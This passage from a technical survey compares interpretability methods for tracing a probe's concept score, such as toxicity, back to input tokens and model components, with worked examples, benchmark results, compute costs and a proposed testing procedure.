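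People who favour starting from concepts can answer that researchers already know many of the properties they worry about, and can read one without explaining the whole network. Zou and colleagues also note that their method works with unlabelled texts, even ones the model wrote, which avoids annotators' biases. But the question they put to the model still names the concept, so this only reduces the problem.

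Supporters of explaining a network by its parts also have good answers to their critics. Zou and colleagues objected that finding circuits took a lot of manual work, which was fair in 2023 but is less so now that software can build the graphs. They also argued that a purely circuit-based explanation is incompatible with networks surviving the removal of whole layers, but a circuit with backup components would also survive some damage. A weakness of this approach is that the list of parts depends on the tool that produced it. A sparse dictionary has its own training objective, a different dictionary gives different features, and someone still has to name them.

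Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They propose that researchers treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis and test it against the levels above and below. They cite evidence that information about a task remains readable in the prefrontal cortex after researchers exclude the neurons that respond to it selectively, so looking at single neurons would miss something. But they also cite some image models in which changing single interpretable units alters the output.

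For a toxicity score, following this advice would mean testing whether a handful of features accounts for a toxicity direction, and whether toxicity can still be read without a slur feature that has been found. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders learned different features that covered much the same subspaces. An explanation may therefore be more reliable at one level than at another, and finding out which requires comparing them.

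Zou and colleagues wanted both kinds of research, so the disagreement is mostly about priorities. When explaining an alarm from an existing probe, the trace has to start or finish at the probe's score, because the score is what needs explaining. The argument for working from parts is stronger in an open-ended search for unknown concepts.

Forward decomposition partly avoids the choice, since the concept direction only comes in at the end. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found the few directions that each of his matrices amplifies most and looked up the nearest words. These included "most" and "one" on the output side, which are plausible continuations, and "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side. Some other directions had no clear meaning. The same analysis of a middle layer could suggest concepts that no one had specified, though a person would still have to interpret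 them.

### Tracing down, then editing the prompt

The two approaches work well together on a single prompt. A downward trace produces a short list of words. The researcher then edits those words, reruns the model up to the probe's layer, and compares the change in the score with the predicted share.

The kind of edit matters. In the running example, the frozen trace gives the first token, the insult, a share of 3.00. Three ways of getting rid of the insult lower the score by different amounts:

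| Edit to the first token | New score | Drop from 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a neutral word that attracts the same attention | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| Blank it | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Delete it | 1.00 | 2.25 |

Only the first edit matches the trace, because it changes the content and leaves the attention weights alone, as the frozen calculation assumes. The other two also let the second token take up more of the attention. A gap between the share and the measured drop can therefore show how much of the word's effect comes from attention, and doesn't necessarily mean the trace is wrong. Trying several neutral replacements, as ConceptX could, would help separate this effect from the quirks of any one substitute.

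The edits should include some tokens with small shares. In the harassment report, a frozen trace might assign almost no share to the opening quotation mark. If replacing the mark with a comma sharply lowers the toxicity score, the mark was directing attention to the insult, and testing only the top-ranked tokens would have missed this.

Hong and colleagues came closest to this procedure. They traced a probe to tokens, masked those tokens and ran the model again, but they measured the change in the model's answers rather than in the probe's score. Palit and colleagues measured the change in the probe's score, but they disabled features instead of words. Amara and colleagues edited words and had no internal score to compare. Combining the three methods would be fairly easy for short prompts.

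A researcher can also trace a concept upwards from the probe to see whether it reaches the answer. Hong and colleagues did this for the language of a prompt. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, they split each vector into a part inside the subspace that a language classifier uses and a part outside it. They carried both parts to the top of the model with DePass and looked up the words each part favoured. For a question about the native language of the mathematician Thomas Stieltjes, the outside part favoured "Dutch" whether the prompt was in English, French or German. The inside part favoured common words of the prompt's language, such as "nicht" and "keine" for German.

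The separation was less clean in Qwen2-7B. When the model was asked in English where Charles Pillsbury died, the outside part favoured words such as "order" and "which", but it favoured "Minneapolis" when the question was in French, German or Spanish. This calculation also keeps the attention weights fixed, so it can't show whether the concept changed where later layers attended. To find that out, a researcher has to remove or change the concept's component at the probe's layer and let the rest of the model run normally.

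## Faithfulness and cost compared

Replacing, blanking and deleting the insult in the running example each lower the score by a different amount, so a tracing method can look more or less faithful depending on which edit the test uses.

### The running example, method by method

In this table, a positive number means that the token raised the score. The last column explains each gap from the effect of blanking.

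| Calculation | First token | Second token | Why it differs from blanking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: blank the token | 2.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Exact: replace it with a neutral word | 3.00 | 0.25 | The attention weights stay the same |
| Exact: delete it | 2.25 | −0.75 | The other token gets all the attention |
| CP-LRP, attribution graphs, DePass | 3.00 | 0.25 | They hold the attention weights constant |
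| AttnLRP, query fixed | 1.81 | 0.125 | It halves products, and the softmax bias absorbs 1.32 |
| AttnLRP with a free query, LTP | 1.65 | 0.125 | The query takes some relevance too |
| GIM, query fixed | about 1.8 | 0.125 | It halves products |
| Attribution patching | 3.62 | 0.25 | The slope at the prompt is steeper than the average slope |
| Second-order correction, one step | 2.96 | 0.25 | It leaves out the higher-order terms |
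| Second-order correction, two steps | 2.80 | 0.25 | Same error, but smaller |
| Integrated gradients | 2.88 | 0.37 | It blanks both tokens together and divides their joint effect |
| *DeltaTrace*, Shapley values | 2.875 | 0.375 | They average the two blanking orders |

CP-LRP gives the exact effect of replacing a token, and the two-step correction comes closest to the effect of blanking one. For deletion, AttnLRP's 1.81 is closer to the true 2.25 than the two-step correction's 2.80, but only because the softmax bias happens to shrink the share. Deleting the second token raises the score, but no method gives that token a negative share, because they all compare the prompt with one in which the token's position still exists and takes up attention.

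### What each test measures

A deletion test removes tokens one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest share, and records the score after each removal until no tokens are left. If the ranking is good, the score falls early. A second run removes the tokens with the smallest shares first, and a good ranking then keeps the score high for longer. An insertion test starts from blank text and restores the tokens in ranked order.

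These tests depend only on the order of the shares. Multiplying every share by ten wouldn't change the result, so a deletion test can't show whether an insult contributed 3 points or 30. The best method can also differ between the two runs. On the SST film-review sentences, You and colleagues found that AttnLRP was best at choosing which words to remove first, while leave-one-out was best at finding words that could be removed with little effect.

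Correlation with leave-one-out uses the sizes of the shares as well as their order. For each prompt, the researcher removes one token at a time and correlates the resulting changes in the score with the shares, then averages the correlations over many prompts. Methods score well if they predict the effects of single removals in the right proportions, even if the overall scale is wrong. How the tokens are removed also matters. You et al. hid each token with the attention mask, which corresponds to deletion rather than blanking in the running example.

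Correlation with activation patching works the same way for heads, MLPs or neurons, except that patching uses replacement instead of removal. Researchers who care about the scale of the effects report an error instead of a correlation, as Zhang and Wang do for the five components with the largest exact effects.

Circuit tests keep a set of components and replace everything else. Let $m(C)$ be the score when only the circuit $C$ keeps its original activations, $m(N)$ the score of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score when the software replaces everything. Faithfulness is

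$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the full model scores 5, the fully replaced model scores 1 and the circuit scores 4.2, the faithfulness is 3.2/4, or 0.8. Circuit completeness uses the same formula, but the software replaces the circuit and keeps the rest. This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of shares adding up. A result of 0 is ideal and means that nothing outside the circuit can produce the score. If the score without the circuit is 2, the result is 0.25, and the trace has missed a backup route.

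A single circuit size is an arbitrary choice. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combine the results in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $k$ is the proportion of edges in the circuit. CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. CMD rewards circuits that behave like the model, so 0 is best. Suppose three equally weighted sizes have a faithfulness of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0. The CPR is 1.0, which looks perfect, but the CMD is 0.33.

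CMD is the better metric for tracing a concept because a circuit can get a CPR above 1 by leaving out components that work against the answer, such as the routes that carry calming words in a toxicity trace.

Both measures also give small circuits very little weight. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges make up only 1% of the area, even though 1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small is about 325, more than most people would want to read. A random ranking scores about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, mainly because the series ends with the complete model, whose faithfulness is always 1.

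### Why rankings change with the test

Removing words makes a text unnatural, which You et al. list as a limitation of their leave-one-out measurements. Using activations from a second real prompt is safer, because each component then has a value it would have on real text. But the combination of activations from the two prompts may never occur naturally.

A benchmark's choice of replacement activations also favours methods that use the same kind. In GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, edge attribution patching (EAP) had a CMD of 0.03 when it estimated the effect of swapping in activations from another prompt, and 0.29 with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since their benchmark scores circuits by swapping in activations from another prompt.

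Attention self-repair can mask the effect of deleting a redundant token. If two identical insults with a value of 4 share a head's attention, deleting either one leaves the score at 4. Leave-one-out therefore gives both insults an effect of zero, the same as a neutral word that the head ignores, while CP-LRP gives each insult 2. CP-LRP's ranking does well on a deletion test, because the score collapses once both insults are gone. Its correlation with the leave-one-out effects can't be computed, because those effects are all zero.

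Edin and colleagues compare such cases to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers fire at a prisoner, stopping only one doesn't save him, so testing the soldiers one at a time suggests that neither caused his death. GIM's assumption that several attention weights change together helps it on some tests and hurts it on others. It did well on MIB, where the software replaces many edges at once. But when Zhang and Wang compared GIM's five highest-ranked heads with the five that mattered most in exact single patches, the lists shared only 24% of their heads on factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 46% for plain attribution patching.

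Even for single components, whether a method reduces error can depend on which components are measured. On factual prompts with Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the median error over all attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, but raised the error on the five most important heads from 69% to 75%. The two measures have different denominators, so the sizes of their percentages aren't comparable. The error on the top five heads matters more for a trace that someone will read.

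Circuits built from whole heads and MLPs also do much worse on MIB than circuits built from edges. In GPT-2 Small on IOI, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.38 with whole components and 0.03 with edges. The benchmark counts each component as all of its outgoing connections, so including one useful head uses up a large share of the connections a circuit is allowed. The higher CMD therefore doesn't mean that attribution patching ranked the components badly.

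### Finding a known answer

Another kind of test checks whether a trace picks out the words that ought to matter. The subject–verb test by Arras and colleagues compared methods from several families on the same sentences, and the best method depended on the model. Simple gradients varied even more between models. Ranking tokens by gradient size found the subject in 78% of sentences with BERT-base, the same as AttnLRP, but in only 28% with Llama-3.2-1B, where a random ranking found it in 24%.

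The choice of measure mattered as much. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Measure | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject among the top two tokens | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Share of positive relevance on the subject | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Tokens with the "right" sign | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

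AttnLRP comes first on two measures and does worse than random on the third, the sign measure. The sign measure assumes that every token outside the subject should have a share of zero or below, and Arras and colleagues conclude that this assumption is wrong. Words outside the subject can also add to the evidence. Similarly, a toxicity trace that gives some positive relevance to words around an insult isn't necessarily faulty.

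In GPT-2 Small, where ALTI-Logit led on the top-two measure, CP-LRP put slightly more of its positive relevance on the subject (0.37 against 0.34).

The test assumes that the model relies on the word that matters grammatically, but the model may have used another cue, such as "these" before a plural noun. More data wouldn't fix this. Arras and colleagues kept only sentences that the model completed correctly, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Toxicity tests have the same problem, since human annotators can mark the insult in a sentence but not what the probe responds to.

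### Removing words from hateful posts

The comparison closest to toxicity is the HateXplain removal test by Edin and colleagues, in which higher is better.

| Model | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
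| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

AttnLRP and GIM are close to each other. Integrated gradients is erratic, matching GIM on one model and having no effect on another. Edin and colleagues chose GIM's temperature partly from its results on HateXplain with Gemma-2-2B, which may give GIM a small advantage here. Again, the target was the model's answer, not an internal score.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

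MIB compares methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues tested each model only on tasks it could do reasonably well. In their own comparison, EAP-IG did best overall.

Edin and colleagues later added GIM. The next table shows CPR for the three model-task pairs where all these methods have results.

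| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Information flow routes | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.23 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but fell behind EAP-IG on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures exactly only the effect of replacing one edge, which may not predict the effect of replacing many. In a small model they trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the true edges worse than a random ordering did.

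Across all 11 combinations, GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG. The two scored about the same on CMD. Because the CMD calculation ignores the signs of the estimates, Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage is mainly in distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones. GIM's 2.47 means that its circuits preferred the correct answer, on average, about two and a half times as strongly as the full model did, so they are good at the task but don't represent the model faithfully.

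*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight methods that three teams submitted to the benchmark. One of them, the hybrid ensemble in the table, averages three kinds of edge attribution patching with a method that learns which edges to keep. Another team recalculated the scores on resampled prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. This method's CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 on IOI in all four models, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where plain EAP had 0.09. That test set has only 50 questions, so small differences there mean little, but a difference of 0.36 is not small.

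A method for scoring complete routes had equally uneven results on IOI, with a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen. Nearly every recent method gets 0.02 or 0.03 for GPT-2 on IOI, so a new method's success there is weak evidence of how it will do on other models.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested relevance patching (RelP) on Llama in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. RelP and plain EAP both had an average CMD of 0.08, and EAP-IG had 0.10. So for connections between whole heads and MLPs, an ordinary gradient did as well as the newer rules.

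At the level of single neurons, the choice of method mattered more. On subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, RelP produced circuits of about 200 neurons with nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. It did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting, with one backward pass instead of ten. RelP's neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, but only when the neurons came from the MLP's wide hidden layer. Circuits built from the entries of the MLP's output vector were about 100 times as large.

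### What a trace costs

This comparison uses a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer, a residual stream of 4,096 entries and an MLP width of 14,336, like Llama-3.1-8B. The probe reads the top layer. If it read a layer halfway up, each pass would take about half as much compute.

Memory use depends mainly on whether the method needs a backward pass, which uses activations stored from the forward pass. These include about 1.4 billion hidden values in the MLPs, 1.0 billion attention weights, and roughly 0.8 billion numbers in vectors as wide as the residual stream. At two bytes each, they take up about 6 GB on top of the model's weights. A forward pass alone needs only about 0.2 GB because it can discard each layer's activations as it goes. These figures are estimates from array sizes, not measurements, and software that recomputes activations can use less memory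 but takes longer.

| Method | What it covers | Forward passes | Backward passes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | All tokens and heads | 1 | 1 | 6 GB |
| Attribution patching | All tokens and heads | 2 | 1 | 6–7 GB |
| Second-order correction, batched | All heads | 2 | 2 | 12 GB or more |
| Second-order correction, separate | 1,024 heads | 1,025 | 2,048 | 12 GB or more |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | All tokens | 100 | 100 | 6 GB |
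| Integrated gradients, 10 steps per head | 1,024 heads | 10,241 | 10,240 | 6 GB |
| Activation patching | 1,024 heads, all positions together | 1,026 | 0 | 0.5 GB |
| Activation patching | Each head at each position | 1,024,002 | 0 | 0.5 GB |
| Leave-one-out | All tokens | 1,001 | 0 | 0.2 GB |
| Forward decomposition | All tokens, any number of concepts | Work of about 1,000 | 0 | 8 GB per layer |

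Forward decomposition takes a lot of computation, about as much as leave-one-out, because each token's part has to go through the network separately. Both methods can skip the positions before the token in question, which saves roughly half the computation. ALTI-Logit avoids most of this work by storing fractions instead of vectors. Arras and colleagues list it as taking two forward passes.

The two rows for second-order correction calculate slightly different things. Zhang and Wang describe a batched version that covers all heads in two backward passes. It multiplies the matrix of second derivatives by all the changes at once, which mixes in the interactions between components. In the running example, correcting the tokens separately gives 2.96 and 0.25, while the batched calculation gives 3.07 and 0.35. The batched version takes little computation, but its estimates are less accurate for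 removing one token at a time.

Measured times can differ from what the pass counts suggest. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang's software took 1.6 seconds with plain EAP, 4.9 with EAP-IG and 5.8 with the second-order correction. Testing the resulting circuits on MIB took another 12 to 24 minutes, whichever method had found them. In a model this small, a faster attribution method saves almost no time if the researcher also tests the circuit. The choice matters more in Llama-3.1-8B, where Zhang and Wang estimate that running integrated gradients on each head separately would take 25 GPU-days per task. The second-order correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on their larger models.

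A transcoder must be trained before the first trace, which Ameisen and colleagues estimated would take 3,844 GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. If a forward pass takes 0.05 seconds, leave-one-out on a 1,000-token prompt takes about 50 seconds, so the same GPU time would be enough for about 277,000 such prompts. Training a transcoder is therefore a poor use of GPU time for someone who only wants to know which words mattered. Using one makes more sense when the intermediate features are of interest, or when someone has already published a transcoder for the model.

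Building the graph also takes a lot of compute. Each active feature needs one backward pass, and Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder has 88 active features per token, so a complete graph for 1,000 tokens would need 88,000 passes. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits don't require training a transcoder, but their results on subject–verb agreement don't show that neurons would describe a toxicity trace as clearly as features do.

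### A test for concept scores

Nearly all of these comparisons measure effects on a model's output. To test a trace of a concept score, the researcher has to edit the tokens and measure the score at the probe's own layer:

1. Choose prompts that played no part in training the probe, and fix the direction, layer and position.
2. Run the trace, and record the top-ranked tokens and their shares before making any edits.
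3. Replace each of those tokens with several neutral words of the same token length. Run the model up to the probe's layer each time and average the changes in the score.
4. Replace all the top-ranked tokens together, in case some of them are redundant.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with randomly chosen tokens, matched for number, word type and rough position.
6. For every edit, also measure the change along random directions.
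7. Compare the changes with the shares in size as well as in order.

Comparing the traced tokens with random ones shows whether the trace did better than chance. The random tokens should be of the same kind as the traced ones, because replacing an adjective with another adjective disturbs a sentence less than replacing a verb or a full stop.

The random directions control for a different problem, which is that replacing any prominent word could move the whole residual stream. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a change of length 20 typically moves the projection onto a random direction by 20/√4,096, or about 0.3. If the toxicity score falls by 3, the edit moved it about ten times as far as it would typically move the projection onto a random direction. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so this control is rather easy to pass. A stricter control is a direction from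 a probe trained on the same texts with shuffled labels.

Tracing the shuffled-label direction is also worthwhile. If that trace ranks the same tokens highest, the method is probably finding tokens that influence everything rather than evidence for toxicity. In the examples Arras and colleagues inspected, ALTI-Logit gave high importance to the start-of-text marker, which is a token of this kind.

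Published studies have done parts of this. Achtibat and colleagues came closest with their sentiment test, because they removed words and measured the classifier's own output, though at the last layer. Neither that test nor the probe experiments by Hong and colleagues and by Palit and colleagues combined token edits, a score from the middle of the model, and both kinds of control.

MIB's second track tests concepts inside a model by checking their effect on the output. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25, which involves carrying a 1. The researcher replaces the features thought to represent the carried digit with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If those features represent the carried digit, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. For features that a supervised method found in Llama, the answer changed as predicted in 54% of cases, averaged over layers, and in 65% at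 the best layer. This tests whether the model uses a representation as its label implies, but not which input tokens produced it, so tracing the carried digit back to the 7 and the 5 would still require the token edits.
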